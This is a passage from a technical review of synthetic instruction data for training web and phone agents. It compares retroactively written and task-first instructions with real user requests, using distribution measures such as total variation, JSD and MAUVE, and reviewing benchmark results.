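where p(k) is the share of instructions with intent k. If all intents are equally common, the perplexity equals the number of intents, and if one intent dominates, it is close to 1. The practice sites had 21 intents each on average, with a perplexity of 13.5. The live sites had 25, with a perplexity of 16.2, so their instructions were about as varied as if each site had 16 equally common intents.

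Both figures depend on how finely GPT-4o divided the intents. Splitting every intent into two equal halves would double the perplexity without changing any instructions. The intents also come from the instructions themselves, so the score doesn't reflect anything the explorer never reached. A set of instructions can also score high and still contain many similar tasks, like those Gandhi and Neubig found on the practice sites.

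A simpler measure of diversity is the number of websites a dataset covers. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 94,000 successful trajectories from 49,000 web addresses. None of the earlier datasets in the paper's comparison covers more than 155 sites. The addresses come from a list of 100 high-traffic sites and from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. A model proposes a vague task, makes it more specific after each action, and finally summarises the recorded actions as an instruction, so the final wording is written after the fact.

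With fewer than two trajectories per address, the data can include only a tiny part of what people do on any one site. The total also counts every site equally, whether it receives millions of requests or none, although Comet's requests were concentrated on a few sites. The program stopped at login prompts and payment requests, so the data from the 49,000 addresses include little of what people do inside their accounts.

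### A varied set can be the wrong one

Suppose 40% of requests at the lamp shop are about tracking an order, 30% about returns, 20% about finding a product and 10% about newsletter settings. Their perplexity is about 3.6. A synthetic set is spread evenly over four other intents: reading the company's history, sorting reviews by date, switching the site's language and opening the press page. Its perplexity is 4.0, so it counts as more diverse than the customers' requests, although the two sets share no intents.

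Real requests are often less varied than synthetic ones, so making a set of requests more diverse can make it less realistic. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions for a document search system with questions that people gave in a survey before the system launched. The synthetic questions were spread over many documents, while the people's questions were short and concentrated on a few pages about topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the people's questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

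Diversity can still be useful, because an agent trained only on the most common tasks may fail on rarer ones that matter to the people who request them. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training data for computer-use agents, treats coverage of a computer's functions and resemblance to everyday use as separate requirements that conflict. A paper that reports only diversity gives evidence only about coverage.

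### Comparing how common each task is

With a reference set, a developer can sort both sets into the same categories and compare the shares. Total variation adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) is the share of real requests in category k and q(k) is the share of synthetic instructions. TV is the share of the synthetic set that would have to move to another category for the two to agree. At the lamp shop, it separates sets that perplexity does not:

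| Set of tasks | Perplexity | TV from customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests | 3.6 | 0 |
| The same four intents, spread evenly | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| The explorer's training set from the earlier example | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| Four other intents, spread evenly | 4.0 | 1.00 |

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to agent benchmarks. It compared them with 76,155 sessions in which one organisation's employees used OpenClaw at work, mainly for jobs involving code and files, and then repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions.

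| Benchmark | TV from earlier sessions | TV from later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.271 | 0.263 |
| WildClawBench | 0.370 | 0.427 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| WorkArena | 0.798 | 0.871 |
| SWE-bench | 0.804 | 0.823 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RealClawBench's first score is low partly because the team built it from the earlier sessions. None of its tasks came from the later sessions, and it still came closest to them, but both sets of sessions were from the same organisation.

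WebArena's score of 1.000 means that none of its tasks fell into a category that these employees used. Lv and colleagues point out that the tasks are different from what people asked of OpenClaw, but not necessarily unrealistic. WebArena would probably score much better against Comet's requests and categories, because people do ask a browser agent to shop.

The categories affect the result in other ways too. Lv and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two:

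JSD = ½ Σₖ p(k) log₂(p(k) ÷ m(k)) + ½ Σₖ q(k) log₂(q(k) ÷ m(k)), where m(k) = (p(k) + q(k)) ÷ 2

JSD runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. RealClawBench differs from its source sessions by 0.029 on broad task types, but by 0.146 on the categories used for ranking benchmarks, presumably because those are finer. The paper treats values below 0.05 as a sign that filtering preserved the mix of requests. But in the lamp shop example, spreading tasks evenly across the right four intents gives a JSD of only 0.04, even though a fifth of the tasks are in the wrong category.

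Comparing categories works well for checking subject and intent because it mostly ignores style. "cheap desk lamp pls" and a 16-word instruction to buy a particular lamp both count as shopping. But wording can still cause the model to assign the wrong category. If a labeller writes "Navigate to the returns page", the model may classify it as browsing, though a customer would go there to return something.

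### Measuring the wording

The simplest measure of wording is length. Sun and colleagues report that OS-Genesis's phone instructions average 18.0 words, compared with 18.7 for human-written ones and fewer than ten for the two task-first sets. Its web instructions average 19.7 words, close to the roughly 17 in Computer Agent Arena. So retroactive instructions are not always much longer on average than people's. The averages don't show whether OS-Genesis has any four-word requests, or how much its instructions leave open.

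Lv and colleagues use fixed text patterns to check each instruction for eight features, such as naming an existing folder, specifying a format or giving a way to tell when the work is finished. RealClawBench's instructions have an average of 6.37 of these features, compared with 0.38 for WebArena's. However, the team had rewritten the employees' messages as self-contained instructions. The paper's sample task specifies an output path, seven class names and a screen resolution, which is probably more than the employee typed. The paper doesn't report scores for the original messages, so a high score isn't evidence that an instruction sounds like a user's.

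### Telling the two sets apart

Another test is to train a program to tell real instructions from synthetic ones and then try it on examples it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The best possible classifier would reach

accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV now covers every difference the classifier can detect, including style. If it could detect only intents, its accuracy at the lamp shop would be 60% for the evenly spread set with the right intents and 100% for the set with four other intents.

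Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared simulated chatbot users with real ones. They gave 24 simulated users, all language models, the goals of real people who had wanted help with coding or writing. Another model described how each user behaved, and a simple classifier using embeddings of those descriptions distinguished simulated users from real ones 91% to nearly 100% of the time.

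The simulated users had real people's goals, so the classifier was mostly detecting how they behaved, not what they wanted. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced people's terse, businesslike messages and added too many greetings and thanks. These were conversations, not instructions to web agents, but a labeller is also a language model writing for an imaginary user.

Small differences in style can reveal that text is synthetic. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found spelling errors in about 16% of people's search queries but only 5% of those written by AI agents. Given equal numbers of each, a classifier that labelled every misspelt query human and every other query synthetic would be right 55.5% of the time ((16% + 95%) ÷ 2). The agents' queries also contained fewer question words and repeated the same terms more often, so a classifier that used all three clues could do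 better. Adding typos to the synthetic text could make it harder to detect, but wouldn't make the tasks more realistic.

A shared subject can instead make two sets look alike. When Mehri and colleagues measured the raw conversations rather than the descriptions of behaviour, all the simulated users seemed close to real people, because they used similar words about the same goals. The same two sets can therefore look nearly identical or easy to tell apart, depending on which features of the text a researcher measures.

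### Precision, recall and MAUVE

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether a synthetic set contains things people never ask for or leaves out things they do. Precision and recall separate these:

precision = synthetic instructions with a real request nearby ÷ all synthetic instructions

recall = real requests with a synthetic instruction nearby ÷ all real requests

"Nearby" means the two embeddings are within a chosen distance. In the explorer's training set for the lamp shop, every item is a task that some customers want, so precision could be 100%. Recall would be at most about 60%, because the set has nothing on tracking orders.

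*OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of both kinds for synthetic phone tasks, with the AndroidWorld benchmark as the reference. Only 3.5% of the instructions had a similarity above 0.7 to a test task. The researchers wanted a low figure, to show that the training data did not copy the test. If the reference had been users' requests, the same 3.5% would have been a poor result, because it would have meant that few instructions closely resembled what people ask for.

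To measure recall, Cheng and colleagues had a model split the test tasks into functions, such as creating a calendar event and setting its start time, and check how many appeared in the synthetic instructions. Recall rose as they added instructions. Adding instructions can't lower recall, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

Mehri and colleagues grouped similar behaviours into 500 clusters and used a related pair of measures:

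missed behaviour = Σₖ p(k) log(p(k) ÷ q(k))

invented behaviour = Σₖ q(k) log(q(k) ÷ p(k))

where p(k) and q(k) are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster k, adjusted slightly to avoid dividing by zero. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 0.261 for missed behaviour and 0.265 for invented behaviour. Two groups of real people with similar goals scored 0.025 on both.

MAUVE combines the two kinds of error in one number. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, explains the procedure. A program embeds the real and synthetic texts, sorts them all into clusters, and counts how much of each set falls in each cluster. It then compares both sets with a series of mixtures of the two:

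R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Here P and Q are the real and synthetic shares, and λ goes from 0 to 1. Each mixture R gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)). KL is the same kind of sum as in the two formulas above, and c is a fixed scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve. A score of 1 means no measured difference, and a score near 0 means almost no overlap.

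Differences in length alone can sharply lower a MAUVE score. *GEMCo* (2026) describes a set of artificial German counselling conversations made to stand in for confidential real ones. Random halves of the real messages scored 0.940 against each other, but the shorter half scored only 0.060 against the longer half. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports that scores for AI-written engineering documents rose considerably once the prompts set their length.

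Researchers can check whether length explains a low score by comparing messages of similar length. One part of GEMCo scored only 0.195 against the real messages and 0.196 against real messages chosen to match its lengths, so length does not explain the difference. The team attributes it to the tone of the role-play and to the shared case descriptions that the role-players worked from.

In the same study, the artificial and real conversations had very similar shares of each counselling strategy (JSD 0.0035), but the MAUVE score for all the artificial messages together was 0.560. A set of retroactive instructions could likewise match real requests in its mix of tasks but not in its wording, and a low MAUVE score would not show whether the mix or the wording was the problem.

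### Asking whether a task is realistic

Ratings need no reference set, but they depend heavily on what raters are asked. For *AgentSynth* (2025), which generates desktop tasks from sequences of subtasks, people rated 91% of 100 sampled tasks as feasible and realistic. They were asked whether a real person could plausibly complete the task with standard software. NNetNav's instruction to switch a forum profile to German and Accra time would pass easily, though few people would ever ask an agent to do that.

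Murty and colleagues call an instruction plausible if it suits the type of website, such as searching for clothes at a clothes shop. This is a much weaker test than whether customers want it, or how often. In *OpenMobile*, experienced annotators compared 50 pairs of instructions. They rated Cheng and colleagues' instruction more complex in 68% of pairs and OS-Genesis's in 10%, and judged the two equally sound in 48%. A more complex instruction may be better practice for an agent, but many real requests are simple.

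A language model can rate thousands of instructions cheaply, but it usually has only the text to go on. It can assess an instruction's grammar, completeness and fit with the site, but not how often people make that request. An instruction that names the lamp, its colour and its price may therefore get a better rating than "another one like last time", even if customers type the second far more often. This mismatch is more likely when the same model writes and judges the instructions, since both steps may rely on the same assumptions about how users write. Mehri and colleagues' simulated users were overly polite, which suggests that such assumptions can be wrong. OS-Genesis prompts the labeller for "realistic" tasks, which relies on the same assumptions before any judge is involved.

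A judge of realism without usage data is missing relevant information, and an experiment on task completion gives some indirect evidence of how much that can matter. Lv and colleagues had a model judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Its verdicts agreed with people's 31.7% of the time when it received only the task, the grading criteria and the agent's final output, and 81.5% of the time when it also received records of what the agent had done. The experiment didn't test realism. It also doesn't show a preference for fluent text, because without the records the model rejected finished work more often than it accepted unfinished work.

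An easy, direct test would be to have a model tidy the wording of real requests without changing the task, then ask the judge to rate the realism of both versions. The originals are real by definition, so if the tidied versions got higher ratings, the ratings would reflect style.

### What a sound comparison would report

The reference set matters as much as the formula. WorkArena's total variation distance from OpenClaw use rose from 0.798 to 0.871 between the two periods, although WorkArena had not changed. A sound comparison would therefore describe whose requests the reference set contains, which product those people used, what the researchers removed, and the dates covered. Comet's categories would be a reasonable starting point for browser tasks, but its data end in October 2025.

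It would also compare real requests with other real requests, because two random samples from the same users will never match exactly. These samples need to be the same size as those in the main comparison. GEMCo's JSD of 0.0035 was only just outside the usual range for random halves of the real data. When the researchers resampled the real data at the sizes of the two sets they were comparing, 95% of the values were below 0.0020, so 0.0035 was much more clearly outside the range.

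A paper that compares instructions written after the fact with real requests should report subject, wording and difficulty separately. For subject, it should use the same classifier to sort both sets into the same categories, and list the largest differences as well as the total variation distance (TV), since a TV of 0.3 could come from one missing task or from small errors in 50. For wording, the full range of lengths and the share of requests that leave a choice open are more informative than an average. If the paper gives a classifier or MAUVE score, it should also report that score with the two sets matched for length. For difficulty, the same agents should attempt samples of both sets, and the same grader should score them.

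## Do agents trained this way succeed on tasks written by people?

Agents trained this way do better on tasks written by people than the same models did before training, and usually a little better than models trained on task-first data. How much the instructions contribute is harder to tell, because training also teaches an agent where things are on particular sites, how to carry out a plan, and even how to format its actions.

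Learning the format a test requires can explain much of a model's improvement. Sun and colleagues trained three small models on OS-Genesis data. Before training, two of them completed none of the WebArena tasks and could hardly produce an action in the required format. After training, they completed 8% and 10%. Such a rise from zero is therefore weak evidence about the instructions. Comparing two copies of the same model trained on different instructions is more informative.

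### Retroactive against task-first instructions

Three teams have made such a comparison. The scores are percentages of test tasks completed.

| Comparison by | Model trained | Test | Task-first data | Exploration-first data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 9.8 | 17.4 (OS-Genesis) |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | WebArena | 7.1 | 10.8 (OS-Genesis) |
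| Murty and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WebArena | 4.2 | 7.2 (NNetNav) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WebArena | 11.5 | 13.3 (OS-Genesis) |
| Wang and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | WebArena | 13.3 | 14.6 (OS-Genesis) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 16.8 | 16.6 (OS-Genesis) |

AndroidWorld is a set of tasks on an emulated phone, and a program checks the phone afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. Sun and colleagues used 112 of the tasks, so the difference in the first row is about eight tasks. GPT-4o wrote the instructions and carried them out for both kinds of data. The OS-Genesis set had 1,000 trajectories. The two task-first sets had 1,000 and 1,500, and the table gives the better of their two results.

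The WebArena test used one task from each of the 241 templates. The untrained model completed 18 tasks, the agent trained on OS-Genesis data completed 26, and the better task-first agent completed 17, so task-first training did not help on this test. OS-Genesis's gains came mostly from the forum and the code-hosting site. On the shop, the OS-Genesis agent's score fell from 12.5% to 7.1% after training. Still, the other two models also did better with OS-Genesis data on both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

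The order of exploring and writing may not explain it either. OS-Genesis samples its trajectories according to their grades, and the description of the task-first sets includes no such grading. Its phone instructions were also nearly twice as long as the task-first ones. A longer instruction explains more of the recorded actions, which could make the instruction and its trajectory easier to learn from, whether or not anyone would phrase a request that way.

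In AndroidControl, another test, the agent sees each screen from a person's recorded session and has to predict the next action. Given only the overall goal, Qwen2-VL-7B got 44.5% of steps right after OS-Genesis training and 39.4% after task-first training. With an instruction for each step as well, it got 74.2% and 71.5%. The step instructions roughly halve the gap, so part of OS-Genesis's advantage seems to come from better planning from the goal. Only 20 of the 833 apps in this test had come up while OS-Genesis was collecting its data.

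Murty and colleagues came closer to isolating the instructions. In a small experiment, GPT-4o-mini did every job in both pipelines, the same outcome check filtered both sets, and the sets were the same size. For a third set, they kept NNetNav's instructions, discarded the trajectories, and had GPT-4o-mini attempt each instruction from the start. An agent trained on this set completed 6.0% of WebArena tasks, which splits NNetNav's advantage in two:

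7.2 − 4.2 = (6.0 − 4.2) + (7.2 − 6.0) = 1.8 + 1.2

The 1.8 points come from changing the instructions and the 1.2 from using the explorer's own trajectories. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On MiniWoB++, a collection of simple artificial web pages, changing the instructions contributed 8 points and using the explorer's trajectories contributed 12.

The paper's text gives NNetNav's advantage over task-first data as 12 points on MiniWoB++ and 1.2 points on WebArena, but in its table the advantages are 20 and 3 points. The figures in the text fit a comparison with the table's row for regenerated trajectories.

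Wang and colleagues reran OS-Genesis and a task-first method to compare them with their own system, SynthAgent. GPT-4.1 generated all the data, with up to 500 pairs per site. The WebArena percentages are consistent with a test of 226 tasks, in which case OS-Genesis would have led by four tasks with one model and three with the other.

On Online-Mind2Web, the 300 tasks on live websites that Xue and colleagues assembled, the lead disappears. The scores in the table are averages over three automatic judges, two of which put the task-first agent slightly ahead. Neither agent had any training data from these websites, so the lead may disappear because exploration mainly teaches an agent about the sites it explored. If exploration had produced instructions more like people's, some of the benefit should have carried over to new sites. But the differences are small, so the evidence for this explanation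 is weak.

Since OS-Genesis works from single steps, only the NNetNav comparison involves instructions that describe a whole session.

Writing an instruction last doesn't make up for a poor trajectory. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt Explorer, which writes its instructions after the fact. Training on the data it produced cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's WebArena score from 8.8% to 4.4%. The exploring agent kept changing its goal, and 68% of its trajectories ran out of steps before finishing. This was a rival team's reconstruction, so the original system might have done better.

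### Do human-written instructions train better agents?

Sun and colleagues found that two models trained on human-written tasks did worse than models trained on an equal number of OS-Genesis trajectories. They took 500 human-written tasks from AndroidControl's training set, chosen to suit the apps in AndroidWorld, and trained the two models on GPT-4o's trajectories for those tasks. The result suggests that resemblance to people's requests isn't what matters most in training data.

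Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the tasks didn't fit the environment and that GPT-4o may have misread what the writers wanted. Either problem could keep GPT-4o from carrying out a realistic instruction. For example, a task can suit an app but mention a contact or file that isn't on the emulated phone. OS-Genesis's instructions, by contrast, came from exploring the emulated phone.

GPT-4o was also a weak agent by current standards, completing only 23.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks. Suppose it completed 30% of the human-written instructions and 60% of the retroactive ones. With 500 instructions of each kind, an agent trained on the human-written ones would learn from 150 correct demonstrations, and an agent trained on the retroactive ones would learn from 300. The second agent could easily score higher even if its instructions were much less like what people ask for.

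In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues used 1,000 crowdsourced trajectories from AndroidControl, in which people had both written the tasks and carried them out. This time the agents trained on human data did better. Agents trained on OS-Genesis data reached more than 80% of their average success rate, which doesn't mean that 80% of the OS-Genesis instructions were realistic. If the agents trained on human data scored 20%, for example, those trained on OS-Genesis data would score above 16%.

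Agents trained on human-written instructions did better than agents trained on OS-Genesis data when people had carried out the instructions, and worse when GPT-4o had. This reversal fits a difference in execution much better than a difference in wording, though the two experiments also used different numbers of trajectories.

In evaluating SynthAgent, Wang and colleagues also trained agents on WebArena's own test tasks, using GPT-4.1's attempts as demonstrations. The training instructions therefore matched the test exactly. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 16.4% after this training, compared with 20.8% after training on SynthAgent's synthetic tasks. UI-TARS did better with the test tasks, scoring 23.5% compared with 17.3%. For Qwen, the exact match did not make up for having fewer and probably poorer demonstrations. GPT-4.1 completed only about a quarter of the test tasks, so most of its demonstrations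 were probably failures, and WebArena has only 812 tasks, while SynthAgent could produce up to 2,500 task-demonstration pairs.

Tasks written by people aren't always possible, either. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a task-first pipeline in which a language model writes a task for each of 150,000 websites. When people tried to carry out tasks for 100 sites, they completed 54% of the human-written tasks and between 75% and 89% of the model-written ones, depending on the model. The human-written tasks were as feasible as the model-written ones on popular sites, but only about 40% were feasible on obscure sites. The people who wrote them were inventing tasks for sites they didn't know, whereas a customer who wants to return a lamp has already dealt with the shop.

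### What a change of site costs

The main NNetNav experiment used one labelling method on two groups of sites. Murty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from WebArena's practice sites, from 15 live sites, or from both, and then tested it on tasks for each group:

| Sites in the training data | WebArena tasks completed | WebVoyager tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1.0% | 4.4% |
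| WebArena's practice sites | 16.3% | 28.1% |
| Live sites | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Both | 14.9% | 34.1% |

An agent trained on the other group of sites scored about seven points lower on each test, a relative drop of 42% on WebArena and 20% on WebVoyager. In the PersonaCUABench experiment, rewording the instructions lowered agents' scores by 36%. The comparison is rough because the agents and scoring differ, but a change of site can evidently lower scores as much as a change of wording.

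The agent trained on the matching group did better on 15 of the 18 sites tested. Training on a similar site from the other group didn't always work as well. The live data included GitHub, but the agent trained on that data completed only 5.6% of the tasks on WebArena's code-hosting site, compared with 18.4% for the agent trained on the practice sites. Training on both groups gave slightly lower scores than training on the matching group alone.

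Newer agents seem to transfer better. Cheng and colleagues collected all of OpenMobile's data in AndroidWorld's apps, but also tested their agents on the benchmarks AndroidLab and MobileWorld, which include apps missing from that data. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score roughly doubled on all three benchmarks, from 25.5% to 51.7% on AndroidWorld, 10.6% to 22.7% on AndroidLab, and 7.7% to 14.8% on MobileWorld.

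Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on A3-SYNTH, which contains tasks from WebArena's sites. Its score rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena and from 33.3% to 51.5% on the basic tasks in WorkArena, an office platform that wasn't in the training data. They suggest that skills such as filling in forms and reading tables carry over between platforms. If so, instructions don't have to cover every site, but they would still have to cover the skills that people's requests call for.

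In the InSTA experiments, synthetic data helped most when there was little human data. Trabucco and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the right action at each step. Adding synthetic data raised the score on Mind2Web by 89.5% when the agent had only 32 human actions to learn from, and by 12.1% when it had 256. When they used all of Mind2Web's human training data, replacing a fifth of the training mix with synthetic data made little difference on the benchmark's official test.

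The same replacement raised the score by 156% on 500 other tasks. These were InSTA's own tasks, chosen only from those its agent had apparently completed. Both the sites and the way the tasks were written were new to the agent trained on human data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. But it does show that an agent can look much better on synthetic tasks without improving on tasks that people wrote.

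### Where the scores stand now

The OS-Genesis and NNetNav results date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved enormously since. The most recent scores available for these benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Early exploration-first agent | Newer agent trained on synthetic data | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 17.4% (OS-Genesis) | 64.7% (OpenMobile, April 2026) | 73.7% (UI-Venus-1.5, early 2026) |
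| WebArena | 16.3% (NNetNav) | 41.5% (A3-SYNTH, April 2026) | Above 70% (systems of several agents, early 2026) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 16.6% (OS-Genesis, rerun by Wang and colleagues) | 23.6% (SynthAgent) | 61.3% (Operator, spring 2025) |

The last column is probably out of date too, since even its newest entries are more than six months old. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models through the same tests, has a top score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with Operator's 61.3%. GPT-5 with a program called SeeAct got that top score, the best of 22 combinations of model and agent program. The lower figure doesn't mean that agents got worse, because Operator wasn't among the 22 and its score came from human graders.

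Better starting models explain much of the rise. Qwen3-VL-8B already completed 47.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks before OpenMobile's training raised that to 64.7%, while Qwen2-VL-7B completed 0.9% before OS-Genesis. The early comparisons between kinds of instruction therefore used models that could barely operate a phone or a website. These experiments don't show whether a stronger model, which can already do this, would benefit more from realistic instructions or cope with unrealistic ones.

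The newer pipelines also use retroactive instructions less. OpenMobile and A3-SYNTH both start with exploration, but a model then writes new tasks and an agent attempts them. Using 1,500 trajectories for each, Cheng and colleagues got 48.3% on AndroidWorld with OpenMobile's instructions and 34.1% with OS-Genesis's. A third version, which used OpenMobile's prompt but gave the model only one exploration session to work from, reached 45.3%. Most of the improvement over OS-Genesis therefore didn't depend on combining information from different sessions.

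### What a benchmark score leaves out

Xue and colleagues concluded from Online-Mind2Web that earlier results on web agents had been too optimistic. Browser Use, an open-source agent with a reported score of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, completed 30% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Three other agents also scored about 30%, including SeeAct, which dates from early 2024.

A language model wrote most of WebVoyager's tasks, after being given some modified Mind2Web tasks and prompted to write more. NNetNav scored 35.2% on WebVoyager tasks for 13 of the 15 live sites that its explorer had visited, so WebArena is the better test of how it does on tasks written by people.

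Human-written tasks also have problems. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks from 2023, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They replaced or reworded some of these. The finished set leaves out vague tasks, so an agent can do well on it without interpreting one. The researchers also gave each agent the right starting page and told it not to use Google. This makes sense for testing navigation, but a customer might not know which site to start from.

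The choice of judge can change an agent's score more than the choice of training data. Wang and colleagues used three automatic judges to assess the SynthAgent-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Online-Mind2Web. It scored 31.7% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 15.7% with GPT-5.1, and 23.3% with Xue and colleagues' WebJudge. GPT-4.1, which had also produced the agent's training data, was the only judge to rank this small agent above GPT-4.1 itself. With a newer starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, SynthAgent's data raised the score by about eight points according to two of the judges but by only 0.3 according to GPT-5.1.

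Fixed checks can also reject successful attempts. Xue and colleagues reproduce results in which people accepted 55% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at WebArena tasks, while the benchmark's own checks accepted 31%. If such checks reject unusual but valid solutions, they may favour agents that learned the expected approach in training.

The scores are still useful. An agent that improves on tasks written by people who had no part in its training data has learned something that transfers, and comparisons within one test and one grader are reasonably fair. But an agent can improve because its demonstrations are better, even if its instructions are no more realistic. When Lù and Reddy removed the written reasoning from A3-SYNTH's trajectories and kept the instructions the same, the WebArena score fell by 7.9 points, three quarters of the gain from training.

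Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied which models carried out the tasks. Scores on AndroidWorld ranged from 33.8%, when the model being trained learned from its own successful attempts, to 48.3%, when a stronger model stepped in to correct its mistakes. That range is as wide as the difference in scores between training on OS-Genesis's instructions and training on OpenMobile's.

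### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the source of the instructions and then tests the agents on real requests. Lù and Reddy note that someone could train the same model on data from several pipelines, including NNetNav and InSTA, but they leave this to future work. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because each pipeline also has its own sites, executor and filter.

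A better experiment would compare sets of training instructions for the same sites, including some where people have accounts and past orders. One set would be requests that people had made on these sites because they wanted the result. A second would be retroactive, a third task-first, and a fourth could come from paid annotators. The sets would be the same size and refer to the same accounts.

One strong agent would then attempt every instruction from the same starting state and with the same step limit, including the retroactive instructions, which already have trajectories. Using the explorer's recordings for those would change the demonstrations as well as the wording. NNetNav's regenerated set avoids this problem, but it had no human-written instructions to compare with.

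The executor will still fail more often on some sets of instructions than on others, which gives the sets with fewer failures an advantage. Keeping only successful attempts, in equal numbers, would remove that advantage, but it would also remove the hardest requests, which may be what distinguishes people's instructions from synthetic ones. It would be best to train one group of agents on equal numbers of attempts from each set and another on equal numbers of successes. If agents trained on retroactive instructions did better only in the first group, their advantage would come from those instructions being easier to carry out.

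The test would use new requests from other people, including vague and impossible requests. Some would concern the training sites and others would concern sites no agent had seen. Ideally, the people who made the requests would judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. Each agent should also attempt some unused instructions from the other sets. If an agent did well on retroactive instructions but poorly on requests, that would be direct evidence of a gap between the two.

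The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. For 20% against 25%, that is roughly 1,100. For a difference as small as the one Wang and colleagues found on WebArena, 11.5% against 13.3%, it is about 5,400. Giving both agents the same requests would usually lower these numbers, but training is partly random, so the researchers would also need to train several agents on each set.

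Companies that run agents are best placed to do this, because they have the requests and could ask users for permission to use them. An outside team could do part of it using a test platform, where visitors already submit tasks and judge the results. Those requests would reflect the platform's biases, but the researchers would not have written them.

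## What brings synthetic instructions closer to real requests?

Without an experiment of that kind, developers have to judge most remedies by how they work and by indirect evidence. A remedy can also reduce one mismatch while making another worse. For example, several newer pipelines explore much more of a site or app but also prompt the model to leave nothing vague.

### Reaching more of a site

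SynthAgent tries at most two new elements per function on each page, which counters the explorer's bias towards functions with many buttons. It also keeps a list of discovered pages to explore further. *AutoSurfer* describes a similar system that works through a queue of discovered pages, carries over what it learned from one page to the next, and bases its tasks on whole paths through the site.

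SynthAgent's tasks begin as guesses from a single step, like those in OS-Genesis. If a task refers to something that isn't there or lacks an essential detail, or if the agent gets stuck while attempting it, a model rewrites the task to fit what the agent has seen, while trying to keep it in a similar category. The model rewrites each task twice on average. Afterwards, a model removes irrelevant steps from the recording and occasionally reorders the rest.

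Correcting references to things that don't exist makes the tasks more feasible, but filling in missing details can make them less like what people type. If the task is "Return my lamp" and the account shows two lamps, the rewritten version will probably name one of them, but a customer might well leave the agent to find out which one they mean.

Wang and colleagues compare the result directly with human-written tasks, which is rare. They plot SynthAgent's tasks alongside WebArena's using t-SNE, which draws embeddings in two dimensions so that similar texts tend to end up close together. They report that the two sets have very similar distributions. But t-SNE can distort distances and densities, so two sets can look alike even if they contain tasks in different proportions. WebArena's tasks also aren't real requests, because researchers wrote them.

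The judges' ratings of diversity are less informative. GPT-5.1 rated OS-Genesis's tasks slightly less varied than a task-first set (65 against 69), but OS-Genesis scored higher on the average of three judges, including GPT-5.1 (76 against 69).

### Separating exploring from writing

OpenMobile addresses a different limit, that a labeller normally works from one session. Its explorer taps at random for ten actions per session. A program then merges near-identical screens from all the sessions into a map of the app, and a model describes what the controls on each screen do. The model writes each task from one screen, up to four neighbouring screens, and 30 related functions from elsewhere in the app. It could therefore combine a calendar's reminder setting with a repeat option that the explorer found in a different session.

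Cheng and colleagues found that these instructions covered more of the functions needed for AndroidWorld's tasks than an equal number written from single sessions. That is evidence of better coverage, at least of what a benchmark tests.

However, the prompt asks for instructions that describe difficult tasks and specify every detail. Its examples of what to avoid are a request to create a new calendar event, which it calls too broad, and a question about what tasks the user has in a to-do app, which it calls too vague. Many people would ask for both. A filter then discards instructions that score below 4 out of 5 for clarity, and a cap on the number per app keeps the apps balanced regardless of how often people use each one.

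The prompt may also explain much of why OpenMobile's instructions differ in complexity from OS-Genesis's. When annotators compared OpenMobile with the single-session version, which used the same prompt, they rated 62% of pairs equally complex and 90% equally sound.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that resemblance to the tasks an agent will face does matter in training. They removed the synthetic instructions most similar to the test tasks. Removing 10% made little difference, but removing 40% lowered the score noticeably more than removing 40% at random. They attribute this to the loss of core app functions from the training data, so the result is evidence about the instructions' subject matter, not their wording.

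### Starting with real files

An agent can't find much to do in an empty spreadsheet. *OS-Helix* describes a pipeline that pairs desktop programs with authentic files they can open, such as LibreOffice Impress with a presentation. An agent explores briefly, then proposes an instruction and conditions for judging whether someone has carried it out. The team generated about 9,000 instructions this way.

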